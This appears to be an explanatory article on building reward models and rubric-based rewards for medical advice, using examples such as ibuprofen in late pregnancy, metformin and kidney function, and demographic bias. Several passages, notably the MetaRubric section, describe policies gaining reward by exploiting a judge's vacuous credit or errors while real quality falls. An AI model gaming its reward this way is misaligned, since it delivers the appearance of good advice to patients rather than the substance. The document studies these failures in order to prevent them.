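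When a label comes from a patient's record, the fact that decided the treatment has to come from the doctor's notes, and it should be something the doctor knew at the time. The label should also include any preference the patient expressed. Otherwise a reward model may learn to link the choice to the patient's age or kidney function when the patient just didn't want the other treatment.

The most useful entry is probably the change to the patient's profile that would reverse the physician's choice, because it turns one label into a proposed counterfactual pair. A second physician can judge the altered case without seeing the first one's prediction. If the second physician still prefers paracetamol after warfarin is removed from the profile, either the first physician named the wrong fact or another fact in the profile also rules out ibuprofen.

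## Rubrics written for each case and used as rewards

A physician who knows that late pregnancy rules out ibuprofen can record this in a preference label or write it into the grading criteria. A reward model trained on labels has to learn from many examples that the pregnancy was the reason. An AI judge given the criterion "advises against ibuprofen at 32 weeks of pregnancy" only has to check whether the answer does so, because whoever wrote the rubric has already decided which patient fact matters and what follows from it. HealthBench tests models with criteria written for each conversation, and developers now use similar criteria as rewards.

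### A rubric for a pregnant patient

Suppose a woman who is 32 weeks pregnant asks what to take for toothache. From about 20 weeks, ibuprofen can harm the baby's kidneys and reduce the fluid around the baby. Late in pregnancy, it can also make a blood vessel near the baby's heart close too early. Paracetamol is the usual choice. Here are two possible answers:

- Answer A: take paracetamol, not ibuprofen, and see a dentist this week.
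- Answer B: take 400 mg of ibuprofen with food, at most three times a day, and see a dentist this week.

The table applies an invented rubric to both. The rubric's weights follow *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025), which assigns 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to avoiding a common pitfall.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
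| Recommends paracetamol first | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Advises against ibuprofen at 32 weeks | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains the risk to the baby | 0.7 | No | No |
| Tells her to see a dentist soon | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a maximum daily dose | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids telling her just to bear the pain | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

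where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Answer A scores 3.6/4.6, or 0.78, and answer B scores 1.9/4.6, or 0.41.

The ranking is right, but answer B, the dangerous one, still gets a fair number of points for sensible advice about dentists and doses. An answer that only tells her to see a dentist soon and ask her midwife about pain relief scores 0.35. It's not very helpful, but it's much safer than answer B. A policy trained on these scores would still learn to prefer answer B.

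### Generating rubrics from reference answers

Physicians can't easily write rubrics for tens of thousands of questions, so Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write them for about 20,000 medical questions. For each question, GPT-4o received a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

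The judge scored answers in two ways. In the first, it checked each criterion separately and the formula above combined the results. In the second, it read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall, perhaps because fixed weights don't suit some questions. But it makes the reward harder to inspect, because it doesn't show how much the judge deducted for ibuprofen.

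On HealthBench, the policy trained with the single rating scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on ratings without a rubric. But GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would also have scored well on the test.

A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others.

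| What the judge had besides the question and answer | Test score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric generated without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric generated from the reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

A rubric generated without the reference answer helped about as much as the reference answer did. The difference was 0.3 points, which doesn't support Gunjal and colleagues' description of even this weakest rubric as significantly better. The best generated rubrics did about as well as those written by people, but they depended on good reference answers, so somebody would still have to write a reference answer for a patient with five illnesses.

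### Keeping safety separate from quality

An answer could make up for dangerous advice with points for other things. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by splitting each rubric into proficiency (accuracy and completeness), excellence (a bonus for qualities such as empathy) and safety. Of two answers, the one with fewer safety violations wins. Proficiency decides only if the answers tie on safety, and excellence only if they tie on both.

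For training a policy, they combine the parts into one reward:

r = min(S₁ + αS₂, 1 + β) − λS₃.

S₁ is the proficiency score, from 0 to 1. S₂ is the number of bonus criteria met, and S₃ is the number of safety violations. The constant α sets the size of each bonus, and β sets how far bonuses can lift the reward above 1. Because λ is at least 1 + β, an answer with any violation can't score above zero. Suppose β is 0.2 and λ is 1.2, and we use the earlier rubric scores as S₁. If recommending ibuprofen counts as a violation, answer B drops from 0.41 to −0.79, while the midwife answer stays at 0.35.

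Geng and colleagues also trained a reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The model takes the question, the answer and one criterion at a time as input, so the same answer can beat another on empathy and lose to it on safety.

The training set has about 50,000 questions from nine public datasets, with answers by three language models. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics using instructions and examples from physicians. Experts corrected batches of 500 rubrics, which became examples for later batches, until 96.4% of the rubrics passed review. GPT-4.1 then judged which criteria each answer met, and agreed with experts 93.2% of the time. For the test set of 795 questions, physicians checked every answer against its rubric, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.88.

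The table shows, in per cent, how often models picked the better answer under a given criterion and how often they got the final ranking right.

| Model | Proficiency | Excellence | Safety | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMedical reward model, 8B | 90.3 | 92.1 | 87.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5 | 92.1 | 91.9 | 77.4 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8 | 89.1 | 80.0 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 49.7 | 52.2 | 65.6 | 64.3 |

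The trained model's advantage over GPT-5 is almost entirely in safety, where the test has only 230 pairs and the difference is 23 pairs. The same process produced the training and test rubrics, so the model may also have learned that process's definition of a violation.

That idea of safety seems rather different from avoiding contraindications. In the paper's worked examples, answers fail on safety mostly for pretending to be a doctor, for example by mentioning "one of my patients". Another fails because it treats raised enzymes as confirming pancreatitis in a woman with severe abdominal pain, though typical pain and high enough enzymes do confirm it. So the safety score may not measure how well the model would catch a contraindication such as ibuprofen in late pregnancy.

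In the ablations, the researchers removed one part of the method at a time. Scores changed in the expected direction, but the results are hard to interpret because the columns may be mislabelled. The full model's "safety" score of 90.26 matches its proficiency score in the main results, and its "pairwise" score of 88.50 matches one of its safety scores. Depending on which column is really safety, removing the safety data lowered the safety score by 11.1 or 4.2 points, and replacing the strict safety rule with an ordinary penalty lowered it by 7.6 or 1.6.

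### From 7,034 cases to 119 principles

Lyu and colleagues, whose physicians relabelled 7,034 preference pairs, also produced a rubric for each pair. GPT-5.1 drafted each rubric, one physician suggested changes, and a second checked the result. The two physicians accepted 75.3% of the rubrics in the first round and the rest within three rounds. The physicians' work cost about $15,000 and took 632 hours. That is little more than five minutes per case, so many of the checks must have been quick.

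To cover more questions without more physicians, the researchers grouped recurring criteria and condensed them into 119 general principles. They sorted these by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. For each new question, GPT-5.1 chooses the categories, looks up the matching principles (about 23 on average), and turns them into 7 to 20 criteria for that question.

The table compares versions of Qwen3-4B trained with different rubrics for the same 7,034 questions. The last three columns come from LLMEval-Med, a test based on health records and cases written by experts.

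| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | Reasoning | Safety and ethics | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 52.6 |
| Revised by physicians | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 | 55.9 |
| Generated from principles | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 52.6 |

Rubrics generated from principles matched the physicians' rubrics on HealthBench but did worse on all three parts of LLMEval-Med, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. Adding 16,872 more questions with generated rubrics raised the HealthBench score to 52.9 and the safety score to 87.2. Covering more questions may therefore help more, on average, than having a physician attend to each case.

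But average scores are weak evidence of how well a model advises unusual patients. The task categories include pregnancy and medication safety, but not age, kidney function or other illnesses. Some principles apply to everyone, such as following a lay user's instructions about length and format. A principle about medication safety can prompt GPT-5.1 to write a criterion about contraindications, but GPT-5.1 has to supply the fact that 32 weeks of pregnancy rules out ibuprofen. If it writes only "mentions relevant contraindications", the judge has to supply that fact instead. A physician could have checked that step in a rubric for a single case.

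Gunjal and colleagues tested a more extreme version that applied the same criteria to every question, such as whether the answer was concise and correct. This version did worse than rubrics written for each question.

### Credit for content that isn't there

Even with a good rubric, a judge may give credit that an answer hasn't earned. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion is that the answer should ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this "vacuous credit".

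To measure this, they took 1,000 answers from training, each with a criterion that the judge had marked as met. GPT-5.5 deleted the content that met the criterion and left the general statements. For comparison, it also made versions that kept this content but not the general statements. The table shows how often each judge still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
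|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

These figures show that the judges would usually have given credit even if the answers had not met the criteria. Most of the original answers may well have met them, so 70% to 82% is not the share of all credit that is undeserved. Some deletions may also have been incomplete.

In training, this can reward the wrong answer. Suppose GRPO compares four drafts for the pregnant woman: answer A, two copies of answer B, and the midwife answer with the added remark that some painkillers aren't suitable in pregnancy. The midwife answer's correct score is 0.35, below the group's mean of 0.49, so training makes it less likely. If the judge counts the remark as advice against ibuprofen, the score rises to 0.57, just above the new mean of 0.54, and training makes the answer more likely. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with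 these two judges, the model's rewards rose, but its scores from three stronger judges fell.

Their remedy has the judge give each criterion three scores from 0 to 1: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support).

After each training stage, criteria that the policy often fails also gain weight, and a model may reword an unclear criterion, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". As a further check, a small reader model tries to answer factual questions using only the policy's answer.

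The training also uses counterfactual pairs of patients, for which a model adapts the rubric to the changed fact. The answers for both patients go into one GRPO group, so if one patient's rubric is harder to satisfy, good answers for that patient can still score below the group's mean.

With Qwen3-4B, the full method scored 13.0 for accuracy on HealthBench's hardest questions, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Without the coverage and support checks, the score was 1.2 points lower. These are small gains from single training runs, and another variant of GRPO reached 13.3 without any of these changes. Every ablation kept the counterfactual pairs, so the results don't show how much the pairs helped. Fan and Yoon don't report repeating the deletion test with the new scoring.

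### When dietary guidelines conflict

Rubrics are harder to write for patients whose illnesses call for opposite advice, because the writer has to decide which advice takes priority. In *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues (2026) wrote checklists for 76 invented patients, each with one to three of six conditions. Nine models gave dietary advice for each patient in Turkish and English, producing 1,368 responses. The researchers used the checklists to test the models, not to train them.

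One patient is a 46-year-old woman with obesity and an eGFR of 35. People trying to lose weight are advised to eat plenty of protein, but people with kidney disease are advised to limit it. Her checklist requires 37 to 53 grams of protein a day, 1,668 to 1,868 kilocalories, and no rapid weight loss. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, recommended about 50 grams of protein, which was within range, but only 1,500 kilocalories, which the judges marked as a failure.

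Code calculated these targets from rules that a dietitian had reviewed. She approved 49 of the 53 rules as written and corrected the other four. Göz and colleagues acknowledge that other targets could also be right, so another dietitian might accept 1,500 kilocalories.

Three or four AI judges graded each response, and none graded a model from its own developer. To check the judges, the dietitian graded 24 responses without seeing their verdicts. She agreed with the panel on 271 of 300 checklist items, or 90.3%. The panel flagged all eight responses that she considered seriously unsafe and one of the other 16. This is good evidence that the panel applied the checklist as she intended, but weaker evidence that the checklist was right, because she had approved its rules.

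The judges agreed much less when they had to spot dangers without a checklist. They were unanimous about whether a response contained a seriously unsafe recommendation in only 45.1% of cases. This is a good reason to write the danger into the rubric.

Across all nine models, responses fully met 94% of the items about advice to avoid, 52% of those about advice to include, and 48% of those about resolving a conflict. A response can meet an item about advice to avoid by leaving the topic out, which partly explains the 94%. The table shows some models' results in English. The first column includes partial credit, and the second does not.

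| Model | Whole checklist (%) | Conflicts resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 80 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86 | 64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 5 |

The best current models therefore resolve most of these conflicts, at least for invented patients with complete records. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro left about a third of the conflicts unresolved and still scored above 80% overall. For patients with two conflicting conditions, the items about the conflict make up only about a tenth of the checklist's weight. If the total score were used as a reward, a policy would gain little by improving on these items unless they were given more weight.

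### Errors in the rubric itself

A wrong criterion affects every answer to its question, so sampling more drafts doesn't remove the error. To reduce such errors, *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had three language models write criteria independently. A fourth model reviewed them and kept only those that all three had proposed. On HealthBench's hardest questions, a policy trained on these rubrics scored 32.7, compared with 23.6 to 26.0 for policies trained on one model's rubrics. Its average over six medical tests was only slightly higher, at 49.3 compared with 47.5 to 48.9.

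Requiring agreement between models removes criteria that one model fabricated, but it can also remove a correct criterion that only one model generated. For example, two models out of three might miss an unusual interaction between two of the patient's drugs.

Zhu and colleagues also changed the scoring so that an answer earns 1 for each criterion it gets right, 0 for each it leaves out and −1 for each it gets wrong. This raised the score from 32.7 to 36.4. In the toothache example, scoring only the ibuprofen criterion this way would lower answer B from 0.41 to 0.20 and leave the midwife answer at 0.35, so the midwife answer would correctly rank higher.

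A rubric for each case removes one important source of error, because grading no longer depends on the judge's knowledge that pregnancy matters or what it changes. Whoever writes the rubric needs that knowledge instead, and must also choose weights that don't let politeness or advice to see a dentist make up for recommending a dangerous drug. The judge can still misread the answer. The policy isn't given the rubric, so it still has to learn to connect the pregnancy to the right advice.

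A developer can check the rubric author with counterfactual pairs, for example by asking for one rubric for the pregnant woman and another for the same woman when she isn't pregnant. The criterion against ibuprofen should appear only in the first. If it appears in both, the author has made the same mistake as the models that kept the tramadol warning, and the policy will learn that mistake from the reward.

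## Changing race or gender in the prompt: when the reward should stay the same

A man and a woman who sprain an ankle usually need the same advice. A reward model that ranks a clear recovery plan above a vague one for him should do the same for her. Context-sensitive correctness also requires the ranking to stay the same when an irrelevant fact changes.

Much of the research on irrelevant facts concerns race and gender, partly because doctors have treated groups differently without a good medical reason. In one emergency-department study, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid despite similar pain scores (Young and Matthews, 2026, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*). A model trained on records of such care could learn the same difference.

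### The same answer under two prompts

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model with the best pairwise accuracy in Zhou and Li's tests. It used pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race (Black or white) or gender (female or male) and called for the same response. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored each answer under both prompts. The researchers kept only answers with no racial or gendered wording to swap, so the text was identical both times.

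| Change to the prompt | Average gain | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the Black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black to white | 0.243 | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Female to male | 0.236 | 0.379 | 0.088 |

The white prompt produced the higher score in 69.0% of comparisons, and the male prompt in 73.8%.

Two effects are mixed here. Let C be the bonus that any answer gets under the white prompt, and b the bonus that an answer gets under the prompt it was written for. When an answer written for the white prompt is scored under that prompt instead of the Black prompt, it gains both bonuses, so C + b = 0.331. An answer written for the Black prompt gains C but loses b in the same switch, so C − b = 0.153. That makes C about 0.24 and b about 0.09. For gender, C is about 0.23 and b about 0.15.

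The test probably misses the most openly tailored answers, since those tend to mention the person's race or gender. The figures are also averages of individual answers' scores, so they don't show how often the ranking of two answers reversed.

### Which bonuses cancel

C is the larger effect, but it does no harm in GRPO, because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a policy writes four answers about the sprained ankle, two with a detailed exercise plan and two with more reassurance and less detail. The table shows what happens when the reward model adds a bonus under the woman's prompt.

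| Prompt | Scores (detailed, detailed, reassuring, reassuring) | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 1.10, 1.10, 1.00, 1.00 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Woman, 0.24 added to every draft | 1.34, 1.34, 1.24, 1.24 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Woman, 0.15 added to reassuring drafts | 1.10, 1.10, 1.15, 1.15 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

Adding 0.24 to every draft's reward raises the group's mean by 0.24 and does not change the advantages. Adding 0.15 only to the reassuring drafts reverses the advantages, so the policy learns to give men exercise plans and women reassurance. This danger is greatest when drafts are close in quality. If the detailed drafts had led by a full point, the same bonus would not have changed the ranking.

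If every draft written for the woman received exactly the same amount, b would cancel too. But b shows that the shift depends on the answer's content, and drafts for the same patient also differ in content.

A constant bonus still matters if a developer compares scores across patients. For example, a developer who trained only on answers scoring above 1.2 would discard more of the answers written for Black patients, even if those answers were just as good.

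### Labelling when the attribute matters

Demir and colleagues built 2,582 prompt pairs, 1,636 for race and 946 for gender. The language model Kimi K2.5 changed or added the demographic description, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled each pair using a policy the researchers had developed with domain experts. A pair is "invariant" if both prompts should get the same response, "dependent" if a correct response needs the attribute, such as when it changes a health risk, and "agnostic" if either approach is reasonable.

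| Source of the prompts | Invariant | Dependent | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 881 | 87 | 176 |
| Three general sources | 856 | 292 | 290 |

About 44% of the pairs are therefore medical, but only 87 medical pairs test whether a model uses race or gender when it should.

### Four corrections to the training

The simplest correction, Response Matching, penalises the policy when the two prompts lead to different probabilities for the next word. This also penalises harmless differences, such as "she" instead of "he". In the experiments, the two answers often began alike but later diverged despite the penalty.

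Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts and uses the average. An answer that scores well for only one group loses some reward, but it can still beat an answer that scores the same for both. For example, an answer that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, which beats an answer that scores 5 for both groups.

Reward Expectation Matching compares the average reward for the two groups' answers, μ and μ′, and adds the loss

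½(μ − μ′)².

A reward model's scores have no common scale across prompts, and μ and μ′ come from different prompts. Even if the policy gave Black and white patients identical answers, C alone would create a gap of about 0.24, and the correction would push the policy towards worse answers for white patients and better ones for Black patients.

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching avoids this by making each comparison under one prompt. Write x for the woman's prompt and y for an answer to it, x′ and y′ for the man's, and τ for a program that swaps gendered words. The loss is

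½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²,

where E means the average over the policy's answers. The first half asks whether the man's answers, reworded for a woman, would score as well under her prompt as the answers she actually got. Any constant bonus for her prompt appears in both averages and cancels.

The program τ follows fixed word lists and grammar rules, which could cause problems with medical text. For example, it would turn "women who are pregnant should avoid ibuprofen" into a warning for pregnant men, and the reward model might give that a lower score for reasons unrelated to bias.

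### What the corrections achieved

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with ordinary GRPO and with each correction, using only invariant pairs. The starting model had learned from conversations that never mentioned a person, and it treated the groups much alike. Ordinary GRPO raised the reward model's helpfulness scores but made the answers less even-handed. Of the five versions, three AI judges scored the one trained with ordinary GRPO lowest on all four measures, which were keeping the same substance, assumed ability and tone across groups, and avoiding needless remarks about race or gender.

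For example, one prompt was about helping a grandmother find a Medicare plan. When the prompt described her as Black, the model trained with ordinary GRPO wrote that she needed "culturally competent, patient-centered support" and suggested searching for a "Black Medicare navigator". The model trained with the transformed correction gave mostly practical steps for both versions of the prompt, such as checking the grandmother's current plan and its costs.

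The transformed correction earned the highest judge scores, and all five versions reached similar rewards on prompts that mentioned no demographics. But none of the corrections fully preserved the starting model's even-handedness. They also left the reward model unchanged, so it would still have the same bias if a developer used it to pick the best of several drafts.

Demir and colleagues trained further versions of the policy on a mixture of prompts to test whether it could still use race and gender where they matter. They corrected the reward only for the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for the rest. On dependent pairs, the judges' scores fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed near their starting level with either Reward Symmetrization or the transformed correction. On multiple-choice questions that call for treating groups differently, however, the model trained with the transformed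 correction answered fewer correctly than the one trained with ordinary GRPO. So even a selective correction can leave a model somewhat less likely than it should be to use a relevant attribute.

These results combine medical and general prompts, and the judges often disagreed about individual answers. The results are better evidence about the training method than about the safety of medical advice.

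### "I am a woman" in the answer

The direction of a reward model's bias seems to depend on its training data. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short statements such as "I am a woman" to the start of otherwise identical answers. They trained a reward model based on Llama 2 7B, now an old model, on votes from a Reddit legal advice forum. It scored answers starting with "I am a woman" above the same answers with no added statement 98.8% of the time, and above the same answers starting with "I am a man" about 90% of the time.

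The preference sometimes outweighed quality. The model normally agreed with people's choices 79% of the time, but agreement fell by 18 percentage points when only the worse answer began with "I am a woman".

Models trained on other Reddit forums also favoured "I am a woman" over "I am a man", and usually "I am black" over "I am white". Models trained on Anthropic's preference data, where machines wrote the answers, favoured prompts with no such statement, and "I am white" over "I am black". The underlying language models had different preferences, and training on preference data made them more alike. This suggests that the preference data is the main source of these preferences.

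The experiment shows that irrelevant words about identity can sway a reward model. But a statement at the start of an answer describes the adviser, so the experiment doesn't measure how the patient's identity affects the ranking.

Kumar and colleagues reduced the bias by making three copies of each training pair, adding random statements to the answers and keeping the original label. The statements then affected accuracy much less, and accuracy without them changed little. The method assumes that the added statement never changes which answer is better, which is reasonable when the statement gives an adviser's gender but often wrong when it gives a patient's.

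### Demographic effects on clinical advice

Several large studies have tested whether a patient's background changes the advice language models give, but none tested reward models. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds. Across more than 1.7 million recommendations, the models suggested CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups.

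A later study, *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026), found some effects in the opposite direction. It gave 12 models 100 invented cases, each in a neutral version and 33 versions with different patient descriptions. Asking five questions about each version, ten times each, produced 2.04 million responses. Compared with the neutral version, models recommended mental health referral 12.2 percentage points less often for Black transgender women and 7.7 points less often for homeless patients. They recommended brain imaging 4.0 points more often for low-income patients. A fixed adjustment for each group that corrects the advice in one setting would therefore distort it in another. The differences were smaller when the case contained clearer diagnostic information, so a fuller patient profile may help more than a fixed adjustment.

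Young and Matthews found no clear racial or sex bias in pain treatment. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models on pain cases, changing only the patient's race and sex, and compared each patient with a white man. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. Pain ratings were the same to within one point on a ten-point scale, but the evidence on opioids was less precise. The choice of model and settings had a much larger effect. For the same white male patient, the share of responses that gave the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

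Their study also measured how often answers changed when the prompt stayed the same. In earlier work they cite, a clinical AI agent's repeated answers to one prompt disagreed 17.9% of the time in decisions about caution with controlled drugs such as opioids. If a researcher changes the patient's race and 18% of such answers change, race may have had no effect. This matters more for an AI judge whose verdicts vary than for a reward model, which normally gives the same score to the same input.

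Doctors' judgements can provide another baseline. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the gender or tone of medical cases and collected 7,356 physician judgements and 226,191 model responses. In cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same, their average accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points after the changes, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. These models are old, but the results by type of change are still useful. Across all the cases, emotional or colloquial wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points, and tone generally affected it more than gender did. Tests of irrelevant facts should therefore vary patients' writing style as well as their demographics.

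### One attribute, different decisions

Gourabathina and colleagues used a word list to remove cases about pregnancy, reproductive organs and similar topics before swapping genders. Such a list can't catch every case where sex matters.

If a 70-year-old with diabetes has a blood creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL, the current formula estimates kidney function (eGFR) at about 37 for a man and 28 for a woman. The estimates differ because creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove, and men produce more of it because they have more muscle on average. Continuing metformin at a reduced dose may be suitable for the man, but the woman should stop taking it. Changing "man" to "woman" in the prompt therefore reverses the better answer, even though the case doesn't involve reproduction.

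If the profile gives the eGFR instead of the creatinine, the patient's sex no longer matters to this decision, because the eGFR formula already includes it. So even for one drug, whether sex should be labeled relevant depends on the decision and on what else the profile contains.

Ancestry plays a similar role in prescribing carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug. The gene variant HLA-B*15:02, which is much more common in parts of Asia than in Europe, greatly raises the risk of a life-threatening skin reaction to the drug. Ancestry can therefore help a doctor decide whether to order a genetic test. The test result predicts that risk much better than ancestry does.

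Suppose a developer uses Kumar and colleagues' method on patients, copying every training pair with the sex changed and the label kept. For the metformin question, the copies would teach the reward model to rank the two answers the same way for the man and the woman, and that ranking would be wrong for one of the two patients. Applying the method to every pair would remove some unfair differences but also lead to dangerous advice.

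It is harder to decide when the reward should stay the same if groups differ on average. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese, with "all other conditions" equal. The models chose the low-income child over the high-income one in 40 of 42 decisions. Childhood obesity is more common in poorer families in many countries, but largely because of factors such as diet and access to exercise, which are equal in this question. A reward model should favour advice based on the child's own diet and weight over advice based on the group's average.

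### When medicine withdraws a formula

Medical opinion about race has changed recently enough to affect training data. The first widely used eGFR equation, published in 1999, included race on the grounds that Black people had more muscle on average. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* calls this belief a misconception that led doctors to overestimate Black patients' kidney function for decades.

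The 2009 eGFR equation multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159. A blood test that gave a white patient an eGFR of 27 gave a Black patient of the same age and sex about 31, just above the metformin threshold of 30, so changing the patient's race could reverse the recommendation. Mensah (2026) explains in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* that a 2021 consensus statement recommended equations without race. A preference pair labelled in 2019 could therefore teach a reward model to change its ranking because of a race adjustment that is no longer recommended.

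Kidney function is one of several examples. *From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) reports that medical groups have revised at least eight clinical algorithms to remove race since 2020, including calculators for heart risk and for vaginal birth after a caesarean. In 2023, American and European respiratory societies endorsed lung-function equations that average across groups.

Some of these changes remain disputed. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports warnings that removing race, which can be a strong predictor, might worsen some disparities. Wallbanks (2026), in *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, accepts that the old lung equations have a racist history but questions whether doctors should ignore physiological variation linked to ancestry. The source and date recorded with each training label are especially useful in these disputed cases because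 they show which pairs to recheck when guidance changes.

### Why overall sensitivity is no measure of quality

It may seem natural to measure how often a reward model's ranking changes with the patient, then call a high figure "personalised" or a low one "fair". Suppose a developer makes 100 changes that should reverse the ranking and 100 that shouldn't. Here are four possible scorers:

| Scorer | Relevant changes that reverse the ranking | Irrelevant changes that reverse it | All changes that reverse it | Correct |
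|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Exactly wrong | 0 | 100 | 50% | 0% |
| Ignores the patient | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

Three of the scorers have the same overall sensitivity, even though one is perfect and another is useless. Tests that shuffle whole profiles have the same problem, because each shuffle changes relevant and irrelevant facts together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of clinical language models, likewise distinguishes a model's ability to name a change that would alter its answer from its stability when only race or sex changes.

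Overall accuracy can be misleading here too, as it was for the patients on warfarin. Of the medical pairs that Demir and colleagues labelled as either invariant or dependent, 91% are invariant, so a reward model that ignored race and gender could do well on them and still reward an answer that recommends metformin to the woman whose kidneys can't clear it.

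## When the patient's history is missing: evidence from real conversations

Suppose someone on warfarin asks a chatbot what to take for a toothache and doesn't mention the warfarin. The reward model gets the same prompt it would get from a healthy adult, so it ranks ibuprofen and paracetamol the same way for both people. Counterfactual pairs can't fix this, because they teach a model to use facts in the prompt. The chatbot might still learn about the warfarin by asking, or from an earlier conversation if the person mentioned it there.

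### Health questions from four countries

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, tested how much difference earlier conversations make. Through a crowdsourcing platform, they paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories. The histories run from December 2022 to February 2026 and contain 202,590 conversations. Of these, 15,555 were about health, and they came from 754 users. The sample isn't representative. In India, for example, 76% of the users with health conversations were men and only 11% were over 35.

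An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each of ChatGPT's replies along with the last few exchanges. It rated the likelihood and severity of harm and the adequacy of the safeguards, then gave an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and a score of 3 or less counted as high-risk. By this measure, 21% to 26% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. The share was 8% to 12% for general health information and 40% to 48% for questions about a condition and its care.

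To build the profiles, GPT-5-mini extracted lasting facts relevant to health from each user's messages, such as illnesses, habits, mental state and income. The profile for a conversation combines everything extracted from that user's earlier conversations. The judge then scored the same replies again with access to the profile. This was possible for 5,657 conversations from 427 users.

| Country | Conversations | High-risk without profile (%) | High-risk with profile (%) | Mean change in score |
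|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3 | 44.4 | −0.69 |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1 | 42.7 | −0.73 |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3 | 51.8 | −0.58 |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5 | 51.1 | −0.62 |
| All | 5,657 | 29.3 | 44.9 | −0.69 |

Most of the changes were towards greater risk. Of the roughly 4,000 conversations that had looked acceptable without the profile, 25.8% became high-risk with it. Of the roughly 1,660 that had looked high-risk without it, only about 150 no longer did.

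The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points in every country. In one conversation, ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises to someone who wanted toned muscles. The judge scored this advice 6 without the user's profile. The user had earlier mentioned surgery on the small intestine, and with that information the judge scored it 1 because heavy lifting could cause a hernia.

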